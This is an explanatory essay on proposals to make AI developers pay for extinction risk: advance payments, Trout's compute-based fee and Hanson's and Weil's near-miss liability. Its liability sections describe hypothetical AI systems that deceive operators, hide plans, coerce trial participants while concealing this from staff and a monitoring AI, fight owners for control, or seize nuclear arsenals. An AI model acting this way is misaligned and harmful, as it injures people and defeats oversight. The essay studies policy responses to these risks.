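# Apocalypse insurance: can AI developers be made to pay for the risk of human extinction?

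## Why ordinary insurance fails against extinction, and what Soares proposed

Apocalypse insurance is a proposal to make companies that develop advanced artificial intelligence pay for the risk that their work kills everyone. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of AI, proposed it in *Apocalypse insurance, and the hardline libertarian take on AI risk*, which he posted on the forum LessWrong as So8res on 28 November 2023. The name is slightly misleading, because ordinary insurance pays after the harm, while Soares wants people to be paid beforehand, since nobody would be left to pay or collect after human extinction. The proposal responds to an old problem in the economics of accidents, that a company can risk causing more harm than it could pay for.

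A company with $10 billion in assets might consider a project that has a 1% risk of doing $1 trillion of damage. Society's expected loss is $10 billion. The company can lose only what it has, so its own expected loss is 1% of $10 billion, or $0.1 billion. If the project promises a profit of $1 billion, the company can expect to gain by going ahead, while everyone else bears an expected loss of $9.9 billion. Economists call this an externality, a cost that an activity imposes on people who have no part in it and aren't compensated.

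Lawyers call a company judgment-proof when it cannot pay the damages a court would award. Damages beyond what it can pay do not deter it. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, the Harvard legal economist Steven Shavell (1986) showed that someone with $30,000 will treat an accident that creates $100,000 of liability exactly like one that creates $30,000. So people and firms take up dangerous activities that they should avoid. In Shavell's example, an electric utility builds a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in losses, because it has only $100 million to lose.

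They also take too little care. Let *x* be the cost of the care a company takes, *p(x)* the probability of an accident at that level of care, *h* the harm and *y* the company's assets. The best level of care for society minimises *x + p(x)h*, but when *y* is smaller than *h*, the company minimises *x + p(x)y* instead. For the company above, halving the risk to 0.5% would reduce expected damage to society by $5 billion but the company's own expected loss by only $50 million, so the company would turn down a safety measure that cost $60 million. This assumes strict liability, under which a company must pay for harm even if it took reasonable care. A negligence rule encourages care better because a careful firm owes nothing, but that also means the firm doesn't pay for the danger that remains.

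Liability insurance, in which an insurer charges a premium and pays for harm the policyholder does to others, can close the gap. Judgment-proof firms rarely want it. If the person with $30,000 bought $100,000 of cover, seven-tenths of the premium would go on losses that person would otherwise never bear. But a government can make it compulsory. In *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, Shavell (2005) imagined someone with $100,000 who runs a 1% risk of doing $1 million of harm. Without insurance, this person expects to pay $1,000. Compulsory cover of $500,000 would cost $5,000, and cover for the full million would cost $10,000, the whole expected harm. If full cover were required, anyone who gains less than $10,000 from the activity would have a reason to drop it.

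Requiring insurance has two problems. First, insurers have to be able to see how careful their customers are. If they can, cutting the risk by a tenth of a percentage point saves the person with $500,000 of cover $500 in premiums, while the same cut is worth only $100 to that person uninsured. If they cannot, insurance makes matters worse, because a fully covered firm has no financial reason to be careful. One commenter under Soares's post, who had worked with insurance law, described a furniture mover who wrecked a family's heirlooms and did not apologise because insurance would cover the damage. Second, the premium may be unaffordable. A fair premium for the company with $10 billion would be everything it owns. Shavell pointed out that such a requirement can shut out people whose activity is worth more than the harm it risks, because they cannot raise the premium in advance.

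### Why the premium for extinction is close to zero

Soares explains ordinary insurance with a pool of a hundred people, each with a 1% risk of causing damage ten times greater than they can pay for. Suppose each owns $1 million, so that one accident does $10 million of damage. The group should expect one accident on average, and if each member contributes $100,000, the pool can pay for exactly one. There is about a one in four chance of two or more accidents, so a sensible pool keeps a reserve. But if the accidents are independent, they are very unlikely to exhaust the $100 million the members own between them, so pooling lets the members take risks they couldn't afford alone.

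Extinction breaks this arrangement because members can cover one another only while most of them are unharmed, and here a single accident kills them all, along with the insurer and every claimant. A fair premium is the probability of a claim multiplied by the sum the insurer will actually pay. After extinction the insurer would pay nothing, so the fair premium is zero whatever the policy promises. A developer could therefore comply with a compulsory-insurance law by buying $1,000 trillion of cover for little more than the cost of the paperwork. Since the fair premium is already zero, making its AI safer would not lower it.

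Holding an uninsured developer liable wouldn't work either, because no court would be left to award damages. Extinction is the extreme case of an uninsurable risk, a risk of harm so large that no firm or private insurer could pay the damages afterwards. Even the richest company is as judgment-proof against it as a bankrupt one. The company's owners and staff would die too, which gives them some reason to be careful. But each of them risks one life, as any bystander does, while most of the profits go to them.

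The post repeats an objection Soares had often heard in conversation, that any insurer would surely sell Alice cheap cover against destroying the world, knowing it would never have to pay. Soares's answer is to make the payment earlier.

### Payment before the harm

The argument starts with libertarians, who want to keep the state's power over individuals to a minimum. A libertarian can consistently object to being punched, or to a neighbour's factory filling the air with lead dust. A common libertarian answer to the pollution is to charge the neighbour for the damage. If the charge is high enough, the neighbour will switch to another metal or find a way to contain the dust.

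Sometimes, however, the damage exceeds what the neighbour owns. A person who takes such a risk without insurance keeps the gains if things go well and leaves others with the losses if they do not. Soares calls this "theft with extra steps" and thinks society should treat it like any other theft. When the harm would kill everyone at risk, the only way to avoid the theft is to pay them beforehand, whether or not the harm later occurs.

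Soares treats the payment as a trade. Each person would presumably accept a given risk of death for some sum. If a developer expects to earn more than all those sums combined, it can pay everyone and still make a profit, and everyone is better off by their own judgment. If it cannot pay, the project is not worth the danger to the people who bear it, and the developer should stop. How large the sums would be, and who would set them, is a separate and harder question. To readers who feel that no sum would be enough, Soares replies that aircraft already fly over their houses and occasionally crash. A strict libertarian might charge the airlines a very small amount for this risk, which would also give them a reason to build safer planes. The comparison shows that people live with small risks of death, but it is weaker evidence that a price exists for a large one, and Soares says the risk from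 AI is not small.

Commenters objected that a payment made in advance is not insurance, that the scheme was too vague to judge, and that it overlooked an existing proposal by the economist Robin Hanson. Soares agreed that the scheme was vague, but said the post was meant to establish two principles, not to propose a policy. The first is that risking other people's lives or property without the means to cover the risk is a kind of probabilistic theft. The second is that where everyone would die, the "premiums" must go to individuals in advance. Soares concluded from these principles that a society that lets AI development continue at the present level of understanding is doing something badly wrong, even by very laissez-faire standards.

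The post makes a free-market argument and then calls for states to enforce a worldwide shutdown of AI development. Soares would have preferred a world in which nobody would trade with companies that did not pay, but no machinery for that exists. He turned to states because they already exist and have managed something comparable with nuclear weapons. This was a last resort after years of technical research had not worked out, and he was not very confident that states would succeed. One commenter asked who would jail researchers who refused to pay, and why that body would not be a state under another name. The post has no real answer beyond the refusal to trade.

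By 2025 Soares was calling directly for a global ban on research and development aimed at superintelligence. In Clearer Thinking's *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025), a podcast interview released that October, he said that building superhuman AI with anything like present methods would be "a death sentence". He argued that developers grow these systems through training and do not understand what comes out. In his view, a system much smarter than people, with aims nobody intended, would use the world's resources for those aims, and people would die as a side effect. Under the ban, governments would monitor specialised chips and data centres, which could keep running existing AI but not train new systems. If a country broke the ban, other states should try diplomacy first and sabotage if that failed.

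The two positions differ less than they seem to. If the risk is moderate, requiring developers to buy people's consent lets only the projects worth their danger go ahead. The same requirement amounts to a ban if death is nearly certain, because hardly anyone would sell their consent.

### Does imposing a risk violate anyone's rights?

Soares claimed that a strict libertarian could accept all this without giving up any principles. Several commenters disagreed, which matters because the case for making developers pay depends on treating the imposition of a risk as a kind of theft.

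Many strict libertarians hold the non-aggression principle, which allows force only against someone who has started to use or threaten it. Murray Rothbard, an economist and leading libertarian theorist, read "threaten" narrowly. In a passage from *The Ethics of Liberty* available from Mises Daily, he insisted that a threat be "palpable, immediate, and direct" and expressed in an overt act. He regarded force against anything more remote as aggression under the pretence of defence. His example was the American ban on alcohol in the 1920s, which its supporters justified by the crimes drinkers might commit. The commenter who raised Rothbard also cited a follower, Walter Block, as arguing that planes overhead violate nobody's rights and that the risks of nuclear power are legitimate. If Block is right, Soares's own comparison counts against him. The commenter blamed the principle, which is too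 narrow if it lets someone run a serious risk of killing everybody.

Another commenter tried to reach Soares's conclusion from the right of self-defence. If Bob stacks dynamite on his own land, right against your house, and lays a fuse, you may stop him before he lights it. Now suppose Bob means no harm but is building a homemade nuclear reactor and badly overestimates his own competence. You may stop him then too, if a reasonable person would be confident that the reactor is likely to hurt you badly. The dynamite arguably passes Rothbard's test, but the reactor probably does not, so the argument requires a broader definition of a threat than Rothbard's. It also requires some agreement about what a reasonable person would believe, and the commenter conceded that there is much less agreement about AI than about reactors.

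A related complaint was that anyone who wants to restrict your freedom can invent an externality, for example by claiming that gay sex might bring God's punishment down on the whole city or that hamburgers might wreck the climate. One reply was that hamburgers do harm the climate, and that a carbon tax should make them slightly more expensive. Another distinguished people who admit that they cause harm but refuse to pay from people who deny that the harm exists; disputes of the second kind need courts that both sides respect. I think the distinction is sound, but the dispute over AI is of the second, harder kind. Chilson (2026), in *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, written for the libertarian magazine *Reason*, disputes the danger itself, and calls the case in Soares's 2025 book with Eliezer Yudkowsky an extraordinary claim without the extraordinary evidence it requires.

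The best libertarian support for Soares comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who accepted only a minimal state that protects life, liberty, property and contract, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* explains. In chapter 4 of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Nozick asked how small a chance of violating someone's rights counts as a violation, and he found no principled place to draw the line. One could multiply the probability by the harm and forbid whatever exceeds a fixed value. But the natural-rights tradition holds that stealing even a penny violates rights, and if a life is worth $10 million, a one-in-a-billion chance of killing someone is an expected harm of one penny. A limit that low would outlaw much of ordinary life.

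A society can then ban a risky act, allow it if the actor compensates the people it harms, or allow it if the actor compensates everyone put at risk, harmed or not. Nozick thought the last rule might be the next best course where nothing can make up for a death, and Soares proposed it nearly half a century later. Nozick also described how compensation after the fact could achieve the same result if people, while still alive, sold a company the right to collect whatever their estates would be owed. With extinction this fails for the same reason as insurance, because nobody would be left to pay the company.

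Nozick would have objected to a payment that leaves people only barely no worse off, because it gives the whole gain from the bargain to the person who imposed the risk. A fair price is one the parties would have negotiated, and the only reliable way to find it is to negotiate. Soares's talk of trade seems to call for such a price, which a developer would have to negotiate with about eight billion people. Nozick expected even the simpler task of measuring each risk and making the payments to involve enormous costs.

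Nozick was torn about people who cannot pay. It seems wrong that some should bear the cost of others' freedom, yet an epileptic whom the law bars from driving might have driven for a lifetime without hurting anyone. Nozick concluded that those who forbid a common and important activity must compensate the person they stop for the disadvantage. They owe nothing for stopping someone from playing Russian roulette on them, or for stopping a manufacturer from using an efficient but very risky process that endangers the neighbours. An AI developer looks more like the manufacturer than the driver, in which case the public could halt the work and owe the company nothing. But Nozick admitted that the rule depends on how one describes an activity. Running a dangerous process is also a way of earning a living, and an AI company could describe its own work the same way.

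## Paying in advance: the price, the objections and a government fee

The simplest way to price a risk of extinction is to multiply the probability of death by the value of a life and the number of people at risk. For the value of a life, economists use the value of a statistical life, which they infer from how people trade money against small risks, for instance when they pay more for a safer car or ask for higher wages in a dangerous job. It does not measure what any particular person's life is worth. If each of 100,000 people would pay $142 to remove a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $14.2 million to prevent one expected death. The US Department of Transportation uses $14.2 million as its figure for 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012.

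At a rounder $10 million per life and a world population of 8.2 billion, a developer that imposed a one-in-a-million risk of extinction would owe each person $10, or $82 billion in total. For a 1% risk, it would owe each person $100,000, or $820 trillion in total, about seven times the world's yearly output. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Jones (2025) did the same calculation for Americans and noted that $100,000 is more than the country's yearly output per person of about $85,000. The payment can exceed a year's income because it covers perhaps forty remaining years of life. But no company could afford it. A developer worth $1 trillion that handed over everything it owned could pay for a risk of about 1 in 82,000.

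Using a lower value of life would reduce the developer's payment, but not by enough to make a large risk affordable. Estimates fall with income because poorer people have less money to give up for safety. The OECD's *Mortality Risk Valuation in Policy Assessment* gives about $1 million for low- and middle-income countries, and $7.1 million to $8.5 million for OECD and high-income ones. Suppose 1.4 billion people are valued at $8 million each and the other 6.8 billion at $1 million. The average is then about $2.2 million, so a one-in-a-million risk costs $18 billion and a 1% risk costs $180 trillion, about a year and a half of world output. The developer would also pay an American roughly eight times as much as a Nigerian for the same chance of death, which would be hard to defend.

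Governments do not spend as if extinction were this expensive. In *Existential AI risk*, a reply to Jones, the economist Chevalier (2025) estimated what the United States pays to avoid being hit by an asteroid. Chevalier put the cost at a generous $3 billion and guessed that the work had cut the chance of an impact wiping out the US population by 0.0012 percentage points over ten years. That saves about 4,000 expected lives at roughly $0.75 million each, a tenth of the value that Jones would use. At that price, a 1% risk to the whole world would still cost $61 trillion. The estimate depends on the guess about how much the work achieved, and spending may be low only because voters struggle with tiny probabilities or countries leave the job to each other. More fundamentally, Chevalier points out that adding up individual lives is an assumption, and that people might value humanity's survival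 at more or less than that total.

One commenter under Soares's post calculated the price differently, using a forecast by superforecasters, people with a strong record of prediction, who put the risk of an AI apocalypse before 2100 at 0.38%. The commenter valued the world at 20 years of output, about $2,000 trillion. Spread over 77 equal yearly instalments, AI companies would pay about $100 billion a year. The commenter called this a vast underestimate because it leaves out the value of life. With lives valued at $10 million each, the same method gives about $4 trillion a year.

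The 0.38% forecast dates from 2023 and was low even then. Jones cites a 2024 survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which the median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on how the question was worded. At 10%, the commenter's method gives about $2.6 trillion a year. The instalments are also spread over too long a period. If most of the danger falls in the next ten years and payments run to 2100, the companies would pay most of the money after the risk had passed, or not at all if humanity had died out. Over ten years, they would owe $760 billion a year at 0.38% and $20 trillion a year at 10%.

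By the same arithmetic, even someone whose actions had a 1-in-25-million chance of destroying the world would owe about $1 million a year. The commenter thought this was close to cheating, but conceded that people may misjudge how large such a chance is when everyone is at stake.

### Would people sell?

All these figures are based on the assumption that the price of a risk is proportional to its size. That is reasonable for the small risks from which researchers derive the value of a life, but doubtful for large ones. A developer that wants people's consent has to pay what they would demand to accept the risk. That amount isn't limited by their wealth, as the amount they would pay to remove the risk is.

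Another commenter would have accepted a 16% chance of death for $1 million, which implies a value of life of $6.25 million, fairly close to the official numbers. But the same person would have refused any amount if they already had $50 million, because more money would add little to an already comfortable life. Since the developer needs everyone's consent, a single rich person could block the project. A poor person could also block it by holding out to be the last to sign and asking for most of the profit. As the danger comes closer, even people who need money value it less, because they have less time to spend it.

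One reply is that a developer might compensate people with longer lives instead of money. One participant in the thread asked whether people would accept a 16% risk of death within ten years for a better chance of living a thousand years or more. Jones reports a related finding from earlier work, that fairly large risks can be worth taking if AI also reduces mortality. People who are already rich benefit less and less from extra wealth, but extra years of life are the same kind of good as the years they risk losing.

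The risk this justifies depends heavily on how much people value the distant future. Someone in the thread compared 60 more years of life with 5,000, discounted each year by 5%, and concluded that the gamble was worth taking up to a 48.6% chance of doom. If doom means dying at once, those figures actually give a limit of about 5%, because at that discount rate 60 years are already worth about 95% as much as 5,000. With no discounting, the limit would be nearly 99%. I don't see how a developer could negotiate one price with people who differ this much.

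Future people raise a separate problem, because a developer cannot pay them and they cannot consent. Soares left open whether they count and how anyone would bill on their behalf, but elsewhere in the post suggested premiums in proportion to everything humanity could ever make of the reachable universe. One commenter thought that counting them would make an unworkable scheme even worse. Paying the living cannot compensate people who will never be born, but if the payment is meant as a deterrent, a government can add future people's interests to the bill and it hardly matters who receives the money. Jones's model can include a term for future generations in this way, but the baseline sets it to zero and still justifies heavy spending on safety.

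Soares suggested making the bill more affordable by letting companies pay partly with a share of the wealth their AI would create. The first commenter saw a large loophole. Suppose OpenAI announced that if it built superintelligence, it would keep 10% of the universe and give everyone else 90%. When the bill arrived, it could offer to keep 9% instead. One percent of the universe is worth far more than $100 billion, so this would count as a generous payment, but the company would have spent nothing and would be just as dangerous as before.

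Soares partly anticipated this. He doubts that the future is a developer's to give away, and asks whether a company should be able to borrow only against the value it adds itself. If a safer rival would deliver the same benefits a few years later, the company adds only the value of having them sooner. This limit would close much of the loophole, but somebody would have to estimate what the rival would have done. Requiring cash would be simpler. A developer with a convincing promise could then borrow the money from investors, who would at least have to give up something real today.

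The commenter's last objection is that a cash rule might price out a project with a 0.38% chance of destroying the world and a 99% chance of creating a permanent utopia. Soares's idea of a trade solves this in principle, because people who expected to live in the utopia would ask for less money, or even pay the developer to go ahead. A formula that counts only the deaths charges for the harm to bystanders but gives no credit for the benefits, and a fair one would have to count both. The objection is weaker if the utopia can wait, because the choice is then between taking the risk now and taking a smaller one later.

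Soares conceded that the scheme was underspecified, and one thing it leaves open is who would set the price.

### Bets on the end of the world

Soares's post suggests large prediction markets with real money. In such a market, people trade a contract that pays, say, $1 if an event happens. If the contract trades at 30 cents, traders think the event has roughly a 30% chance of happening. But a contract that pays out on human extinction is worthless even to someone who is certain it will happen, so its price would stay near zero, as the insurance premium would.

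Auctioning permits wouldn't solve this either. A commenter on a related thread imagined allowing three large training runs a year and selling the right to each. The permits would go to the companies that expected the most profit, which might not be the safest.

In 2007 Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed reversing the order of payment in a bet. Suppose you think the world as we know it will end in 2020, making gold worthless, and I think this will happen in 2030. I pay you an ounce of gold a year from 2010 to 2020, and if you are wrong, you pay me two ounces a year for the next decade. Each of us profits if our date is right. Yudkowsky hoped that many such bets would produce a market forecast.

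Robin Hanson objected that this is just a loan. Its price would mostly reflect interest rates, which combine how much people want money now with how likely they think repayment is, two things that are very hard to separate. Yudkowsky accepted the point. Others noted that someone who expects the world to end has every reason to spend the money and be unable to repay it, and that demanding collateral would remove the benefit of being paid early. An elderly person who doesn't care about their heirs might also take the bet without having any view about the apocalypse.

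Two people can still make such a bet, as the economist Bryan Caplan and Yudkowsky did in January 2017. *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky* (Econlib, 2017) gives the terms. Caplan paid $100 upfront, and Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI that does not share human aims has not ended the world by 1 January 2030. Caplan wins if biological humans are still alive on the Earth's surface on that date. Caplan's heirs would inherit his claim, and Yudkowsky's heirs would inherit the debt if they receive more than $200.

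Caplan regarded the deal mainly as a bet that interest rates would stay below 5.5% a year after inflation, the rate at which $100 doubles in 13 years. This illustrates Hanson's objection. For someone who could earn 2% above inflation, a promise to pay $200 in 2030 was worth about $155 in 2017, so making that promise in return for $100 made sense only if the chance of doom was above about 35%. A different interest rate would change that threshold even if nobody's opinion of AI changed.

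Caplan (2026), in *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, describes a similar bet in which Greg Colbourn received $250 and must repay $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world is still here in January 2030. Because this bet lasts less than four years, the threshold is about 46% on the same assumption. Caplan added that people who truly expected doom would be borrowing heavily to enjoy their last years, and that none of them claimed to be doing so. This argument is weaker than it seems, because someone who puts the risk at 20% would be foolish to borrow at these rates but would still have good reason to want developers stopped.

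The stakes are also too small to reveal much about anyone's real price. Yudkowsky said the aim was to exploit Caplan's perfect betting record in the hope of saving the world. Colbourn has bet larger sums, including the €10,000 in the forum post *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 kEUR that AI will not kill us*, and offered to go as high as $250,000, with a rental house to sell if the bet was lost, partly because a small bet would have less impact. These bets are public statements as much as investments, and nobody could use them to set a trillion-dollar charge.

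### Trout's fee for each training run

Under the most detailed plan for charging in advance, a government would do the charging. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, proposed a compulsory programme for every developer that trains a model above a certain size, measured by effective compute, which is the number of calculations used in training, adjusted for how efficient the algorithms are. The developer would pay a fee for each training run. A government agency would estimate how bad various disasters would be, and experts, including the developers, would answer a regular survey on how likely those disasters were.

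Trout calls the programme insurance, and for smaller disasters the government could cover the losses. It could not do so for extinction, and Trout grants in a footnote that governments are as judgment-proof as companies in that case. For extinction, the fee is then in effect a Pigouvian tax, a tax set equal to the harm that an activity is expected to do to other people. It works by making a dangerous training run more expensive than a safe one, so it doesn't need to build up a fund and would work even if the government spent the money the next day.

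A tax also removes the problem of the single refusal, because it does not need everyone's consent. But Soares's moral argument no longer quite applies, because people who would never have accepted the risk must now live with it, and the money goes to the state.

The experts surveyed need a reason to answer honestly about an event that nobody would survive to check. Trout's solution is the Bayesian Truth Serum, a scoring rule that Drazen Prelec published in 2004. Each expert gives an answer and also predicts how the other experts will answer. An answer scores high if it is more common than the experts predicted. Its score is the logarithm of its actual share divided by its predicted share, and experts earn an extra reward for predicting well. Suppose 30% of the experts say the risk is above 1%, when the group had predicted 20%. Their answer scores log(0.30/0.20), or about +0.41. The other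 answer, at 70% against a predicted 80%, scores about −0.13.

People tend to treat their own opinion as a clue to what others think. An expert who considers the risk high will therefore expect that view to be somewhat more common than the group as a whole predicts, so the honest answer has the best expected score. The agency can pay the reward as soon as the survey closes, without waiting to see whether extinction happens, which is an advantage over a prediction market. But the rule works only if each expert believes that a large enough majority of the others will be honest too.

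Developers have a reason to lie, because a lower estimate means a lower fee. Suppose the agency averages 500 similar estimates and a developer faces a fee of $10 billion. The developer could save about $20 million by answering zero. Trout suggests that the government could either make the rewards for honesty large enough to outweigh the savings or ignore a developer's answer when it calculates that developer's own fee.

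The second remedy is neater, but it gives developers a reason to exaggerate the risk, because each one's answer affects only its rivals' fees. Trout sees this as useful because it makes it harder for developers to agree to keep all their estimates low. Trout would also fine collusion heavily and reward whistleblowers. But exaggerated answers would still be dishonest. The best protection is probably Trout's requirement that independent experts make up the great majority of respondents. If the agency also used the median answer, one developer's lie would hardly change the fee, and developers might answer honestly, mostly because they would gain so little by lying.

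But the independent experts may have a conflict of interest. Trout wants to spend the fees on safety research, and many of the people best qualified to judge the risk do that research for a living, so they would gain from a high estimate. The scoring rule also depends on experts predicting each other's answers from private knowledge, so Trout would bar participants from running their own polls just before the official one. But other people publish surveys of AI researchers, and the government's fee would reveal roughly what the experts had said the year before.

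The rule rewards experts for saying what they believe, but an honest estimate can still be wrong. The superforecasters at 0.38% and the researchers at 5% or 10% may all have been sincere, yet the fee would be 13 to 26 times as large if the government invited the researchers instead of the superforecasters. Trout cites studies that support the method but says it needs more testing, and none of those studies could have tested it on a question like this one.

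The fee might also fail to reward care. Trout criticises the fees in the American nuclear liability scheme because they depended on a plant's maximum power and so gave operators no reason to run it more safely. But Trout recommends a fee that depends on effective compute, and the sample survey question covers any AI trained with a given amount of it. A careful developer and a reckless one would then pay the same for models trained with the same effective compute. To fix this, the survey would have to cover each developer separately, and the experts would need to know a lot about each company's practices. Trout answers that developers can report what their private information implies about the risk without revealing the information itself, but outside experts would not have that information.

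The fees would pay for safety research through a method called quadratic financing. Developers choose which projects to support, and the government adds more to projects that have many backers. The formula adds up the square roots of the contributions and squares the total. If one company gives $9 million, the project receives $9 million and no public money. If nine companies give $1 million each, it receives $81 million, of which the government pays $72 million. This suits research that every developer benefits from and none wants to fund alone. It also gives companies an incentive to back each other's projects to collect the subsidy, which would be easy to arrange with only a few large developers.

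Jones's work suggests that a lot of safety research could be worth funding. Suppose the risk is 1%, a person's remaining life is worth 180 years of consumption, and a 1% increase in safety spending would cut the risk by one part in 10,000, a ratio of 0.01. Multiplying that ratio by the risk and by 180 gives 1.8%, roughly the share of national income that a country should spend. The full model gives 15.8% in its central case. The share falls to little or nothing if the risk is low and research does not reduce it much, and nobody knows how well safety research works.

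No single government would have reason to charge the whole price. If the United States counted only its own 340 million people, at $14.2 million each, a one-in-a-million risk would cost a developer $4.8 billion, which a large company might manage to pay. At 1 in 20,000 the fee would be about $240 billion, and at 1% it would be $48 trillion, which would amount to a ban. A developer could avoid the fee by training abroad. Chevalier warns that if America restricts AI at its own expense, poorer countries in particular may take more risk to gain the business, so a fee in one country could send the risky work elsewhere without reducing the danger.

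## Charging for near misses: Hanson and Weil

Because no court can award damages after extinction, Robin Hanson and the law professor Gabriel Weil would make developers pay after what they call near misses, smaller accidents that could have ended much worse. Suppose an AI system deceives its operators to finish a task, and a few people get hurt before anyone notices. The company would pay those people compensatory damages to cover their losses. It would also pay punitive damages, an extra award meant to punish or deter, based on how close the accident came to catastrophe. Expecting to pay these damages gives companies a reason to avoid whatever leads to both near misses and catastrophes. Unlike Trout's government fee, this charge falls only on developers whose systems do harm.

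### Hanson's formula

Hanson wanted a rule that people could support without agreeing on how dangerous AI is, so it should help a great deal if the risk is high and cost little if it is low. "Foom" is a nickname for the scenario where an AI improves itself so fast that its owners lose control before they notice anything wrong. Hanson (2023) pointed out in *Foom Liability* that this scenario requires many things to happen together, so for every complete version there should be many partial ones. For example, the AI might try to hide its plans and fail, or break free but not be capable enough to do lasting damage.

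Hanson's formula for the damages is *D = (M + H) × F^N*. *D* is what the owner owes and *H* is the harm to the victims. *M*, a sum above zero, and *F*, a multiplier above one, are for lawmakers to choose. *N* is the number of these eight conditions that contributed to the harm:

- the AI was improving itself
- it acted as an agent
- it could do a wide range of tasks
- it deceived people intentionally
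- its owner monitored it negligently
- its values had changed greatly
- it fought its owner for control of itself
- it stole property from someone other than its owner

If *F* is 3, each condition met triples the bill. With *M* at $1 million and *H* at $2 million, four conditions bring it to $243 million and all eight to about $19.7 billion. *M* matters most when the harm is small. An AI that met all eight conditions but did only $10,000 of harm would still cost its owner about $6.6 billion, compared with $66 million if *M* were zero.

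At $10 million per life, the largest of these bills, $19.7 billion, covers the expected harm from only a 1-in-4-million risk of killing everyone. To charge the full $820 trillion for a 1% risk in one such case, *F* would have to be about 11. Hanson hoped to avoid disagreement about the size of the risk, but lawmakers would face it again when choosing *M* and *F*.

Hanson would make the liability strict, as the law already does for dynamite and pet tigers, because courts cannot easily judge how much care is enough with something unfamiliar. Developers would also have to carry insurance to prove they could pay. In 2024 Hanson added that much of the money should go to a far wider group than the victims. That seems wise, since someone who could collect billions for a minor injury might try to get hurt. Yudkowsky, who is much more worried about foom than Hanson, commented, "If this liability regime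 were enforced worldwide, I could see it actually helping."

The blogger Peter McCluskey proposed a variant that relies mainly on the insurance. The most ambitious AI developers worldwide would need cover for $10 billion to $100 billion of damage. He imagined an AI that hacks and blackmails its way into apparent control of several nuclear arsenals, but people shut it down before it clearly harms anyone innocent. The penalty for this near miss might be $10 billion, give or take a factor of ten.

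McCluskey guessed that this would supply only a tenth of the ideal incentive, but was mainly worried about overconfident developers. Such a developer may dismiss the risk of extinction and still respond to an insurer that sees a 5% chance of the developer's system starting a minor war. Even so, McCluskey was not very hopeful. If countries did agree on the requirement, the most likely result, at 55%, was a leaky ban, where clever startups would build dangerous systems that fell outside the legal definition. McCluskey gave the scheme a 5% chance of an important safety benefit and thought that was still a great deal, given the danger.

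### Weil's framework

Weil would replace Hanson's checklist with an estimate of the risk itself. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) called for strict liability, punitive damages for uninsurable risks, and insurance requirements that increase with a model's dangerous capabilities. Tort law lets people sue over injuries other than breaches of contract.

Strict liability matters because negligence is hard to prove when nobody knows how to make advanced AI safe. To prove negligence, a victim must name a reasonable precaution that would have prevented the injury. In the AXRP podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Weil compared this with a car accident. A court asks whether the driver was speeding or drunk, but not whether the trip was worth making or the car needed to be so heavy. Similarly, a victim could not argue that a company should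 never have built its AI. American courts already apply strict liability to abnormally dangerous activities. Weil thinks adding some AI systems to the list would be a modest step, but that courts are unlikely to take it unprompted.

Under the insurance requirement, a regulator would estimate the worst harm a system could do, and the developer would have to find affordable insurance for that harm or raise enough capital to cover it alone. This gives someone more cautious a say when a developer doesn't believe in the danger. But the requirement depends on the other two parts, because a company that would owe nothing has nothing to insure. Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, warned that insurance probably won't work without liability.

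Weil illustrates the punitive damages with a hypothetical AI that runs a clinical trial of a risky new drug. The AI cannot recruit enough participants honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into joining, and hides this from the staff and from a second AI that monitors it. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, or $10 million in total. The court also finds that using this system carried a 0.2% risk of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost of that risk is $2 billion, which is split among the participants, so each receives $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000. The company was lucky that its system failed mildly, and could not have been confident beforehand that it would.

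The sum is right only if a risk of this kind always produces a near miss. If only one such risk in ten produces a near miss, the company expects to pay $200 million for imposing a $2 billion risk, and full deterrence requires an award of $20 billion. If only one in a thousand does, the award would have to be $2 trillion, and the company is judgment-proof again. Shavell and Mitchell Polinsky recommended raising awards in the same way for ordinary wrongdoers who often escape a lawsuit.

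Weil's formula for dividing the damages among victims can make this correction. With *U* for the expected uninsurable harm (Weil writes *N*), each victim receives *U × (Cp/Ct) × (Ep/Ea)*. *Cp* is the victim's compensatory damages, and *Ct* is all the compensable harm that the company should have expected its system to do. A one-in-ten chance of $10 million in injuries is an expected harm of $1 million. Each participant's $100,000 is a tenth of that, so each receives $200 million and the hundred of them receive $20 billion, as full deterrence requires. But Weil also suggests that courts could use the harm the system actually did, as the drug-trial example does, and the total is then only $2 billion. A statute would therefore have to specify whether *Ct* is the expected or the actual harm.

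*Ep* and *Ea* are elasticities. *Ep* is 1 if precautions that halved this victim's expected harm would also halve the risk of catastrophe, and 0.2 if they would reduce that risk by only 10%. *Ea* is the average elasticity over all compensable harms. Victims therefore receive more when preventing their injuries would also have made a catastrophe less likely.

### Missing and suppressed near misses

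The most dangerous AI may give no warning, because a system that can hide its intentions until nobody can stop it would cause no earlier lawsuits. Weil's interviewer worried that the scheme would catch only harmful systems that were not very good at getting away with it. Weil replied that a capable system might still reveal itself early. One that cares only about finishing a drug trial may not mind if people find out afterwards, and another might try to take control and fail. Even if one system would give no warning, a slightly different one might, and the developer cannot be sure which it has built.

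Weil added that the threat of lawsuits can deter developers even if no one ever sues, so a clear statute could work before the first accident. But he conceded that developers and insurers who are confident that no near miss will precede a catastrophe may take too much risk, and that other policies would then be needed. They may do so even if they think a near miss is possible. A company worth $100 billion that sees a one-in-a-thousand chance of a near miss can expect to lose at most $100 million for imposing the $2 billion risk.

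A company could also work to prevent the small accidents without reducing the large risk. It might train its AI never to lie to patients without changing whatever made the AI willing to lie. Under the literal version of Weil's formula, reducing the chance of a near miss from 10% to 1% would raise the award from $20 billion to $200 billion, so the company's expected punitive damages would stay at $2 billion. But a company worth $100 billion could pay only half the larger award, so its expected payment would fall to $1 billion. If it eliminated near misses altogether, it would pay no punitive damages.

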